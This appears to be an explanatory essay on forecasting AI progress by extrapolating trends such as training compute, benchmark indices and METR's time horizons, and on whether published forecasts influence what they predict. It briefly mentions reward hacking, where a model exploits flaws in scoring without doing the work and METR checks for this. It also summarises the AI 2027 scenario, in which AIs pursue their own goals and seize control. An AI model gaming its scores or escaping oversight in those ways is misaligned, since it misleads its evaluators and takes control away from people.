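# Extrapolating trends to predict AI: how it is done, where it fails, and whether forecasts bring about what they predict

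## What extrapolation is and why its use for AI is disputed

Extrapolation means extending a pattern found in past data to times or values outside that data. A shop that sold 100, 110 and 120 umbrellas in the past three autumns will sell 130 this autumn if the pattern holds. That figure is a forecast, which is a statement of what will happen, or how probable it is, that is definite enough to check. Businesses and governments have forecast this way for decades. Armstrong (2001), in *Extrapolation for Time-Series and Cross-Sectional Data*, calls the method reliable, cheap and quick, and recommends it for stock control, some annual budgets and population forecasts.

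Researchers try to predict the progress of AI by extrapolating trends. One such trend is the growth of training compute, the total computation used to build a model. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) estimate that training compute for the leading models has grown roughly four- to sixfold a year since 2010. Another trend is the growth of the time horizon, the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Many predictions of when AI will be able to do most human work are based on trends like these. Critics doubt that the trends can support such predictions, and some add that publishing the predictions helps to make them come true.

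### Extrapolation and three other ways of forecasting

Pure extrapolation, in Armstrong's sense, uses only past values of the thing being forecast. Armstrong's running example is the price of gasoline in the United States, which rose between 1962 and 1981, very steeply at the end. A forecaster with only that series would have predicted more steep rises, but prices fell during the 1980s.

A causal model forecasts a price from the factors that produce it. Armstrong attributes the jump in oil prices in the late 1970s to collusion among producers, and economists generally expect collusion to collapse as members cheat on one another. A model that includes this mechanism would predict falling prices even when extrapolating the trend would predict further increases. But the mechanism is hard to get right. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010)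 compares causal models to sets of equations for a physical process, then notes that nobody has a theory of social and economic change from which to write the equations.

A base rate is the frequency of an outcome among similar cases. To predict whether a new employee will stay a year, Armstrong suggests looking at the last 50 people hired for that kind of job and counting how many stayed. For gasoline, a forecaster could collect earlier commodity price spikes and count how many reversed within five years. This method needs no trend line, but the forecaster has to decide which cases are similar, which is difficult for AI because it has few close precedents.

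A scenario is a story of how events could unfold, not necessarily the most probable one. Herman Kahn developed the method at RAND early in the Cold War to think through nuclear deterrence. An oil company might write one story in which war closes a shipping route and another in which new fields open. According to *Don't Feel Bad If You Can't Predict the Future* in Communications of the ACM, professional futurists usually write several scenarios under different assumptions and do not offer them as forecasts.

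In practice forecasters mix these methods. When Armstrong corrects the gasoline forecast, he still extrapolates, but he adds knowledge about causes. He removes general inflation, which accounted for most of the rise before 1979, and caps the prices of 1979 to 1981 at the highest level of the preceding ten years. Most AI forecasts also mix methods, so it helps to ask how much of a conclusion comes from the extrapolated trend and how much from what the forecaster added.

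### Linear growth, exponential growth and the S-curve

A quantity grows linearly if it gains the same amount each period, and exponentially if it multiplies by the same factor. The table shows three hypothetical quantities that all start at 1. Its last two columns give the heights of the exponential values on a chart 100 millimetres tall whose top edge marks 1,024.

| Year | Linear (add 3) | Exponential (multiply by 4) | S-curve with a ceiling of 1,024 | Exponential, ordinary scale | Exponential, logarithmic scale |
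|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 mm | 0 mm |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 0.4 mm | 20 mm |
| 2 | 7 | 16 | 15.8 | 1.6 mm | 40 mm |
| 3 | 10 | 64 | 60.3 | 6 mm | 60 mm |
| 4 | 13 | 256 | 205 | 25 mm | 80 mm |
| 5 | 16 | 1,024 | 512 | 100 mm | 100 mm |

On an ordinary scale, equal distances represent equal amounts, so the exponential series stays near the bottom of the chart for three years and then rises steeply, even though it quadruples every year. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal multiples, so the same series appears as a straight line. This is why charts of AI progress often have logarithmic axes, and why a straight line on one of them can mean a thousandfold increase in five years.

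The doubling time is how long a quantity growing exponentially takes to double. If a quantity goes from N₁ to N₂ over a period t, its doubling time is t × log 2 ÷ log(N₂/N₁). For example, the scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) puts the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-3 at 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations and that of GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵, which is about 67 times as much, or about six doublings. GPT-3 appeared in 2020 and GPT-4 in 2023, so the doubling time is about six months, or fourfold growth a year.

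Extending that line to the end of 2025 gives a model trained with about 9 × 10²⁶ operations. Sixfold growth a year, the top of the range that Sarma and colleagues report, gives about 3 × 10²⁷, three times as much after less than three years. In *AI 2027*, the fictional model that finishes training in late 2025 takes 4 × 10²⁷, more than four times the first figure and about a third above the second. Two points are very little evidence for a trend, and Armstrong regards fewer than five observations as risky.

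An S-curve starts out nearly exponential, slows, and levels off at a ceiling. In its standard form, the logistic curve, a quantity N with a ceiling K grows at the rate r × N × (1 − N/K). While N is tiny compared with K, the term in brackets is close to 1 and growth looks exponential. As N nears K, that term shrinks towards zero and so does growth. *What a Science Fiction Writer Knows about Predicting the Future*, an essay in Scientific American, gives the example of deer that reach a new island and multiply until they run short of food. It also treats Moore's law, the long-running exponential improvement of computer chips, as the straightest part of a logistic curve whose slow beginning and eventual flattening lie outside the usual chart.

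In the table, the exponential series and the S-curve differ by at most 6 percent through year 3, a gap that ordinary measurement error could easily hide. By year 5 the exponential is double the S-curve, and by year 7 it has passed 16,000 while the S-curve has leveled off below 1,000.

Forecasters shouldn't assume that a trend will level off soon just because it must eventually. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (a sigmoid is an S-curve) recounts how United Nations demographers kept predicting that falling birth rates in several countries were about to level off, while the rates kept falling. Everyone agreed that the decline had to end at some point, but that didn't help them predict when.

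### The assumption behind every extrapolation

Every extrapolation assumes that whatever drove the trend will keep acting in the same way. The trend line only records the past effects of those drivers, and the National Research Council warns that historical data become a poor guide if the drivers change substantially.

The drivers of AI progress include money, chips and researchers, and there are reasons to expect each of them to change. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, a forecaster who co-wrote the scenario, argues that investment, chip production and research staff cannot keep growing at their recent rates for more than a few years unless AI has by then automated a good deal of work. Slower growth in these inputs would slow progress, but progress could speed up if AI takes over much of AI research. Lifland therefore plots the time horizon against "effective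 compute", meaning training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms and data, instead of against calendar time. Predicting a date then requires a separate forecast of how fast effective compute will grow. This method still assumes that a trend will continue, but Lifland thinks the relationship between time horizon and effective compute is more likely to last.

No run of data, however long, can prove that the drivers of a trend will persist. David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, gave the general reason. Any inference from past to future assumes that the future will resemble the past. Logic cannot establish this, because there is no contradiction in a pattern stopping tomorrow. Experience cannot establish it either, because inferring that the future will resemble the past from the fact that it always has relies on the same assumption. Philosophers call this the problem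 of induction, and they have not agreed on a solution.

Hume's problem gives little reason to doubt AI forecasts in particular, though, since it applies equally to the prediction that the sun will rise tomorrow. Causal models and base rates also depend on induction. Predictions differ in how much other evidence supports the expectation that a pattern will recur. Astronomers can predict where a planet will be because Newton's laws have held up in an enormous range of other cases, but technology trends have no such support. The column in Communications of the ACM stresses that these trends depend on human decisions, which people can reverse, and that models of social systems hold up better over short periods than long ones. A critic who wants to reject a particular AI extrapolation therefore needs a more specific argument than Hume's, such as a reason to think that something driving the trend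 is about to stop.

### The scenario *AI 2027*

Much of the argument about AI extrapolation has centred on *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published on 3 April 2025 with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain builds AI agents that speed up its own research, and China steals its leading model. During 2027 the AIs go from automating programming to surpassing the best humans at every cognitive task. Signs emerge that they are pursuing their own goals, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. In the "race" ending the company continues, and by 2030 the AIs have taken control and kill almost everyone. In the "slowdown" ending it switches to a safer way of building AI, which happens to work. *AI 2027* relies heavily on straight-line trends in compute,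 algorithms and benchmark scores only through 2026. From 2027 it raises the trend lines to allow for AI accelerating AI research, and it describes that period as much harder to predict. The authors considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median estimates were somewhat later. In *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander suggested reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

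The group's update of 10 November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), uses both extrapolation and causal modelling to forecast when a company would prefer an all-AI research staff to the best human researchers working without AI. A straight-line extrapolation of AI "research taste", roughly the judgement of which experiments are worth running, gives July or September 2027. An exponential extrapolation of how much researchers say AI boosts their output gives mid-2028. The group's causal model, in which better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, gives a median of February 2027.

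That spread is fairly narrow, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The February date comes only from model runs that match a recent estimate of how much AI is already accelerating progress, made by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Less than three months earlier, an acceleration that large had less than a 4 percent chance in even the most aggressive version of the same model. The group also names METR's estimate as the biggest influence on its overall forecast. If the estimate is wrong, several of these dates could move together.

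### Two charges against extrapolating AI

People raise two objections to this kind of forecasting and often conflate them. One is that extrapolation gives wrong or unsupported answers about AI. The other is that its predictions bring about what they predict.

Critics who consider extrapolation an error object to different steps of the inference. Some doubt that the trend will continue. Sarma and colleagues point out that extrapolation assumes continuity and so cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau. Others accept the trend but doubt what anyone can infer from it. If Anyone Builds It's *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we’ll build smarter-than-human AI?* concedes that a steady trend often continues for another year or two, but argues that nobody knows what value on the graph corresponds to the events people care about.

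Another objection is that trends in technology may not predict how society will change. A Silicon Flatirons conference keynote (2026) gives the example of the economist John Maynard Keynes, who observed in 1930 that productivity was growing at about 2 percent a year and correctly predicted much higher living standards. He also expected a fifteen-hour working week within a century, which looks badly wrong.

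Someone can reject extrapolation and still expect faster change than it predicts. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* argues that forecasters who extrapolate only from tasks AI can already do will dramatically underestimate its future impact, because most of the economic gains will come from tasks it cannot yet do.

A bank run is a familiar example of how a forecast can influence what it predicts. A bank that owes its depositors $100 million and holds $10 million in cash and $95 million in sound loans can pay everyone if left alone. But if a newspaper forecasts that the bank will fail within the week, and depositors believe it, they rush to withdraw their money. The cash runs out, and the bank has to sell its loans quickly at, say, 80 cents on the dollar. That leaves it with $86 million to cover $100 million in debts, so it fails. Such a forecast is self-fulfilling, meaning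 that its publication makes the predicted outcome more likely. If ministers instead respond to the forecast by guaranteeing every deposit that morning, the run never starts and the bank survives. The forecast is then self-defeating, meaning that its publication makes the predicted outcome less likely.

Sarma and colleagues suggest that optimistic AI forecasts attract money and talent, which may speed up development, while pessimistic ones may reduce investment. Saffron Huang, a critic of *AI 2027*, called trying to predict AI outcomes accurately "highly counterproductive for good outcomes" in a post reproduced in Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*. Tang (2026), Taiwan's former digital minister, says of prophecies that once people accept something as inevitable, they adjust their behaviour and help bring it about.

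The two charges are compatible. A forecast can be unsupported when someone makes it and still come true because others act on it. The newspaper, for example, had no good grounds for its story about the bank, but the bank failed anyway. A good track record is therefore a natural answer to the charge of error, but it does little to rebut the charge of influence.

A mixed record is just as ambiguous about whether a forecast influenced events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that AI had advanced on measurable quantities at about 65 percent of the pace in the scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent. This is a fair test of the scenario's accuracy, but it cannot show whether progress would have been faster or slower if the scenario had never been published. Showing that would require knowing what people with money or authority did differently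 because they had read it.

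## Choosing what to measure and saying what a given level means

A forecaster has to choose what to measure before extending a trend. The ideal measure would have a steady history and plenty of room to rise, since a test on which every new model scores 99 percent can no longer show progress. It would also be close to what the forecaster wants to know, such as when AI will be able to do a programmer's job. No measure of AI progress has all of these qualities, so forecasters accept less of one to get more of another.

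### Four kinds of measure

Training compute has grown steadily since 2010 and has no maximum value. But it is an input, like the hours a student spends studying. Better algorithms and data let developers train more capable models with the same compute, so a forecast of compute in 2028 is not enough to predict what models will be able to do that year.

A benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, measures ability more directly but over a narrow range. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out that weak models all score zero on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, even when their abilities differ. OpenAI's o1 and o3, meanwhile, would probably both get nearly full marks on WinoGrande, a much easier test of common sense. Most benchmarks saturate within months or years of release, meaning the best models reach the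 top of the scale. Scores also tend to follow an S-curve over time, so a straight line extended from the steep middle part soon passes 100 percent.

Indices such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combine many benchmarks into one longer scale. The time horizon converts performance into human working time, and it has become the usual basis for forecasts of very advanced AI. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, as calling it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

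| Measure | Steadiness | Room to rise | Closeness to what AI can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Steady since 2010 | No ceiling on the scale, though money and chips may run short | Distant, because it is an input |
| Single benchmark | S-shaped and often short-lived | Little | Close for the skill tested, doubtful beyond it |
| ECI | Nearly straight, with a bend in 2024 | As much as new, harder benchmarks provide | Broad, but in units with no everyday meaning |
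| Time horizon | Roughly exponential since 2019, faster recently | Limited by the cost of building very long tasks | Close for self-contained software tasks, doubtful beyond them |

### How the ECI combines benchmarks

Ho and colleagues, who work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, developed the method behind the index. They give each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, then predict the model's score as σ(α × (C − D)). The S-shaped function σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. If the slope is 1, a model one unit more capable than that should score 73 percent, and one two units more capable should score 88 percent.

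A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best match the real results, here 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The method can compare an old model with a new one even if they share no benchmarks, as long as other models were scored on some of the benchmarks used for each.

The units are arbitrary, so the researchers fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, and the best models gained about 0.55 units a year. Epoch AI rescales the numbers for the published index. The researchers did not use release dates in the fit, so they found the roughly straight rise over time rather than assuming it.

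The index assumes that a single number can represent a model's ability, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is false. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on a coding benchmark than its index score predicts, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on a benchmark that uses images. The "frontier" trend also mixes companies, so extending it means extending the record of whichever company was ahead at the time. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread that a pseudonymous writer began in 2024, observes that the frontier's slope roughly doubled that year because OpenAI's models began improving faster. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025.

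Ho and colleagues matched the capability scores to METR's time horizons to give the scores a meaning. The best-fitting formula for the horizon was e^(3.69C − 4.58) minutes, where C is the capability score, and capability explained 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. For GPT-5 the formula gives about three hours. METR measured 138 minutes with one set of tasks and 214 with another.

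### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR assembles tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task comes with full instructions and usually a program that checks the result. An easy task might be to look up a fact, and a harder one to train a classifier. The longest tasks take a skilled person about 30 hours.

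METR then times paid professionals, who have about five years' relevant experience on average, as they do the tasks. It takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so one hour and four hours give two hours instead of two and a half. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) that a task typically gets about four human attempts. For 29 percent of the tasks, METR had no usable measurement and relied on an expert's estimate.

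Next, an AI model with suitable software tools attempts each task six times. Staff check the runs for reward hacking, in which the model exploits a flaw in the scoring without doing the work, and correct the affected scores.

For each model, METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the chance of success p on a task that takes a person t minutes:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

A more capable model has a higher α. The slope β determines how quickly the chance of success falls each time task length doubles. The left-hand side is zero when the chance of success is 50 percent, so the 50 percent horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. A made-up model with α = 3.6 and β = 0.6 has a 50 percent horizon of 2⁶, or 64 minutes. It has an 80 percent chance of completing a 13-minute task and a 24 percent chance of completing a four-hour task.

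The last step is to plot the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and draw a straight line through the points. If the line rises by 1.7 doublings a year, the doubling time is 12 ÷ 1.7, or about seven months.

People often misread time horizons. The two hours in a two-hour horizon are how long the tasks take people, and models usually finish much faster. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks. For example, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. Because the timed professionals were new to each task, METR compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might do it much faster.

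### How new tasks changed the doubling time

METR's original paper of March 2025 gave a doubling time of about seven months. After a revision in January 2026, the usual figure was about four months. Much of this apparent acceleration comes from comparing different periods and different tasks.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the January revision, increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228. METR added 73, removed 15 and altered 53, mostly because descriptions were confusing, scoring was faulty or models could cheat. It then computed doubling times for several periods.

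| Models included | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (using the original estimates for models before 2023) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The headline change from seven months to four is a drop from 196 days to 131. Leaving out models from before 2023, with the tasks unchanged, accounts for 31 days of the drop. The revision accounts for the other 34.

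New tasks can alter the trend because they don't shift every model's estimated time horizon in the same direction. The estimate for the first version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. GPT-5's horizon was 26 times GPT-4's on the original tasks and 61 times on the revised ones. The two models came out about 29 months apart, so the revision alone shortens the implied doubling time from 6.2 months to 4.9. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty and so reflect a slightly different trend.

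An extrapolation depends heavily on the doubling time chosen. Going from a one-hour horizon to a working month of 167 hours takes 7.4 doublings, which is 4.3 years if each doubling takes seven months and 2.5 years if each takes four months.

METR changed its tasks again in November 2026 for the update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), so any doubling time computed from the new set will partly reflect that change.

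METR needed longer tasks because its January set had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it had timed people on just five of those. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026 METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says that the November tasks include some that are more open-ended and some that would take people far longer than any in the original set.

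The slope of METR's trend line is better established than its height. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis while treating the human completion times as uncertain. Doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but the horizons changed much more. Counting the failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47 percent, and a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3. This is because if every task takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon doubles and the line moves up without getting steeper.

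However, an error that grows with task length would change the slope. This could happen if stronger professionals attempted the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test without more data from METR. In a note for METR, one of the original paper's main authors warns that most of the longest tasks have only estimated times, so a consistent error in those estimates could distort the apparent acceleration of progress in 2025.

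### Equal multiples of time are not equal steps in difficulty

On METR's chart, going from 3 minutes to 30 covers the same distance as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, since both are tenfold increases. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian used METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 AI models to test the natural assumption that these increases represent equal progress.

METR's formula assumes that a task gets harder for an AI by the same amount with each doubling of the time a human needs to complete it. Nguyen and Fithian replaced log₂(t) in the formula with a flexible curve, fitted to the data, that could not slope downwards. One version also gave each task its own difficulty and allowed related tasks to be hard or easy together. This approach comes from item response theory, which test designers use to estimate students' ability and questions' difficulty at the same time.

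The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere, so a half-hour task in the set is not much harder for an AI than a two-minute task. Raising an AI's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes a much smaller improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. To check that they had not just fitted noise, the researchers repeatedly held back a fifth of the task families and predicted the results on those families from the rest. Both of their models were more accurate than the standard method on all 12 measures, and much of the gain came from AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes.

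This doesn't overturn the exponential trend, and Nguyen and Fithian say they do not challenge it. Their method also gives each AI a general ability score that doesn't depend on converting difficulty into minutes. After rescaling, those scores were almost identical to the horizons from the standard method, and closer to them than their own improved horizons were. METR's trend line may therefore be a good record of general ability at software tasks even where it misstates the length of task a model can do.

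Forecasters can't assume that the relationship between task length and difficulty stays straight for tasks longer than those METR has tested. Month-long tasks might be barely harder than week-long ones, in which case a small improvement would let a model that can do the shorter tasks do the longer ones too. If difficulty instead rises steeply, progress measured in hours would seem to stall even while models kept improving. The existing data don't show which is more likely.

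### What does a point on the line correspond to?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) raise a more basic objection in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A forecaster who correctly predicts what value the graph will show in two years still has to say what an AI with that value can do. People know this for the values reached so far because they have used those models, but nobody knows which higher value corresponds to an AI that could, say, run a research laboratory without people. That value might be higher or lower than forecasters suppose, so the objection is no reason to expect slow progress.

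The time horizon seems easier to interpret than other measures, because everyone knows what a month of work is but not what 2.65 capability units are. But its meaning gets vaguer as the horizon gets longer. According to the note for METR, a three-year horizon could mean that the AI can replace someone on a three-year project who gets regular feedback from a manager, or that it can do the whole job alone. METR's tasks could not distinguish between these because none of them at the time involved going back and forth with a person.

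The horizon also depends heavily on the kind of work. METR found similar horizons for mathematics and software, but ones 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen. The same author estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had a horizon of about two hours on METR's software tasks, had one of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

Exponential growth reduces how much uncertainty about the threshold affects the forecast date. Suppose one forecaster thinks that automating AI research requires a horizon of one month of work, and another thinks it requires ten years, about 20,000 hours. Their thresholds differ by a factor of 120, or 6.9 doublings. If the horizon doubles every 131 days, their forecasts differ by about two and a half years. If it doubles every seven months, they differ by about four years. Someone planning for the next decade could tolerate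 that difference. But this reasoning holds only if a long enough horizon would be sufficient to automate AI research, and if the horizon on real work grows about as fast as the horizon on METR's tasks.

### Naam's comparison with work inside OpenAI and Google

Data from inside AI companies offer a partial test of what the horizons mean. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam compared extrapolated horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about how their own staff use AI. Naam found that, at 80 percent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the horizon for OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as Google's.

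The longer horizons in this comparison came from converting models' ECI scores into time horizons, an approach like the one Ho and colleagues used, and not from METR's measurements. Naam also compared the internal figures with a horizon of 26.7 hours for the most advanced models as of 1 September, reconstructed in the same way. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The gap is much bigger here because Naam was comparing the best models available with whichever models the companies' data covered, while the figures of 33 and 41 compare like with like.

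Naam's explanation is that benchmark designers choose tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, while real work is messier. METR's own results support this. The AI agents it tested did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of using automatic tests.

The OpenAI data come from *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (18 November 2026), which covers how much staff use coding agents, how researchers spend their time and where the agents' performance remains uneven. An earlier post in the same series, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), gives a rather different impression. In it, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would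 take a skilled researcher a few days.

The figures of a few days and 12 minutes can both be accurate, because OpenAI's definition specifies well-defined tasks and sets no success rate, whereas the 12-minute figure requires an 80% success rate on the work that staff actually hand over. The first figure is more useful for deciding whether an AI can do impressive research, and the second for deciding whether to leave it unsupervised.

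One of the three criticisms listed in Naam's article is that the ECI may be the wrong measure to convert. The conversion is rough, and a horizon of 26.7 hours lies in a range where METR does not trust even its direct measurements on the task set used until November. But under Ho and colleagues' formula, a model's score would have to be off by about 0.95 units, more than the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5, to create a 33-fold gap by itself. A bend in the relationship between score and horizon at high scores could be a bigger problem. Naam's comparison with *AI 2027* doesn't depend on the ECI and shows even larger gaps, 111-fold for OpenAI and 114-fold for Google, though it tests a scenario rather than a measurement.

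Another criticism is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. Naam replies that Anthropic has not released data as detailed as OpenAI's, and complains that Anthropic made METR redact the most compelling evidence from a report on how much Anthropic's models accelerate AI progress. Without that data, nobody outside the company can tell whether it has such a lead. Even a large lead would not explain the gaps of 33 and 41, because each gap is between horizons of the same models.

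The last criticism, that some of the companies' tasks are impossible, affects the exact numbers most. Staff may ask for things that no one could do, such as fixing a bug that doesn't exist. If 15 percent of requests at every length are impossible, a model must complete 94 percent of the rest to reach 80 percent overall. For the made-up model above, that would cut the 80 percent horizon by a factor of five, from 13 minutes to under 3. If more than 20 percent of requests are impossible, the model has no 80 percent horizon at all, however capable it is. This is less of a problem for METR's tasks because staff check them and skilled people have completed most of them. A factor of five would reduce Naam's gap of 33 to about 7, which is still large.

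Using an 80 percent success rate also adds some uncertainty. The note for METR describes the 80 percent horizon as something of an afterthought. The logistic curve has only two adjustable numbers, so a model that improves on very long tasks can end up with a flatter curve and therefore a shorter 80 percent horizon, even if it does no worse on short tasks than before.

Naam's comparison supports MIRI's objection. Many readers of the extrapolations would have taken a horizon of several hours at 80 percent success to mean that staff could hand over several hours of ordinary work and usually get it back done. That reading seems to have been wrong by a large factor inside two leading AI companies. The comparison also shows that companies can measure how horizons correspond to ordinary work for the models they have, though not for future models, which was the central point of the objection.

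If horizons on internal work grew as fast as METR's, a 33-fold gap would amount to five doublings, or a delay of roughly two to three years. Naam argues that the delay will be longer, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. Four months is a short period, and the mix of work that staff delegate may have changed during it, since people tend to give harder jobs to a better assistant. But if the difference in growth persists, forecasters will need a separate trend for real work, because lowering METR's trend line won't correct for slower growth.

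### Weaker judgement where feedback is slow

METR's November update included tasks closer to the part of AI research that automatic scoring misses. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the researchers considered none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

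The likely cause is how developers train the models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works well in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check an answer within seconds. It is much harder to apply to decisions such as which research direction to pursue, because the results may take months and people may disagree about whether they count as a success.

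Two kinds of task are not much evidence about judgement in general, and grading philosophy is quite different from running an AI laboratory. Still, they are relevant to forecasts like *AI 2027*, in which AI takes over AI research, because choosing experiments is part of that research. If judgement improves more slowly than coding, a model could reach any given horizon on checkable tasks and still need people to decide what it should work on.

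### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law holds that a measure loses its value once it becomes a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s that statistical relationships in the economy tended to break down when governments tried to use them for control. For example, pupils who score well on a vocabulary test they haven't prepared for probably read widely. If teachers drill the words on the test, scores go up without anyone reading more. The scores still measure knowledge of those words, but they no longer indicate how much pupils read.

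AI developers have strong reasons to train their models for benchmarks. They advertise the scores, and any task that a program can grade can also serve as a training exercise. The note for METR concludes from this that an evaluator who wants gradable tasks that don't overstate real-world performance would have to make them more realistic than the exercises AI companies build for themselves, which is hard.

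The pattern of recent progress fits this explanation. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Companies had targeted these fields, where computers can verify the answers. The paper found no speed-up on WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models work without external tools. Epoch AI suggests this may be because recent training hasn't focused on that kind of work, but it had only about a year of earlier data to compare.

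When a company trains its models on programming, their gains on coding benchmarks can reflect real improvement that benefits customers. A forecaster who treats those benchmarks as a sign of general ability makes the mistake of inferring an equal gain in skills that nobody targeted. An index of 38 benchmarks is harder to train for than a single test, but it has the same weakness if companies concentrate on the kinds of task that make up most of the index.

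Reward hacking is worse because the score rises without any gain in the skill. METR looks for it in every evaluation, keeps some of its tasks private and removes tasks that turn out to be easy to cheat on. Open-ended tasks with human judges are harder to train for, but they cost more and their scores are easier to dispute. All of these fixes also make extrapolation harder. Replacing tasks keeps the measure useful but interrupts the series, so the forecaster has to work out how much of the next change in the trend came from the models and how much from the new tasks.

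## Fitting the trend and stating how wrong it may be

Records of AI trends are short. METR's time horizons go back only to 2019, while cost records for some other technologies cover decades. Researchers have used these longer records to find out which kinds of trend line predict best and how quickly the predictions go wrong.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

In 1965 Gordon Moore observed that the number of components on the most economical chip had doubled about every year since 1959. Researchers now use "Moore's law" more generally for the claim that a technology improves by a steady percentage each year. If a technology's cost follows this law, its cost at time t is c₀ × e^(−gt), where c₀ is the starting cost and g is the rate of improvement.

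Theodore Wright, an aircraft engineer, reported a different pattern in 1936. The labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by about 20 percent each time the total number built doubled. If a factory's 100th plane takes 10,000 hours of labour, the 200th will take 8,000 and the 400th will take 6,400. In general, Wright's law gives the cost as a × x^(−b), where x is cumulative production and a and b are constants fitted to the data. For a 20 percent fall per doubling, b is about 0.32.

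Both "laws" are patterns people found in data, though the chip industry also used Moore's law as a plan, which is partly why it held for so long. The two laws give different predictions when the pace of production changes. If production stops, Wright's law predicts that costs will stop falling, while Moore's law predicts that they will keep falling on schedule. But if cumulative production grows exponentially, Wright's law also predicts that costs will fall exponentially over time, and the two become almost impossible to tell apart.

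In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer, Bui and Trancik (2013) compared these two rules and four others on cost and production data for 62 technologies. They used hindcasting, which means fitting a rule to data up to a past year, forecasting later years, and checking the forecasts against what happened. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. The small difference is unsurprising because production of these technologies had tended to grow exponentially.

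AI forecasters face the same choice. A chart of time horizons against release dates is a Moore's-law chart, while Lifland's preferred chart of horizons against effective compute is closer to Wright's law. Both give similar forecasts as long as effective compute grows steadily, so past data can't show which would predict better if investment slowed.

### How forecast error grows with distance

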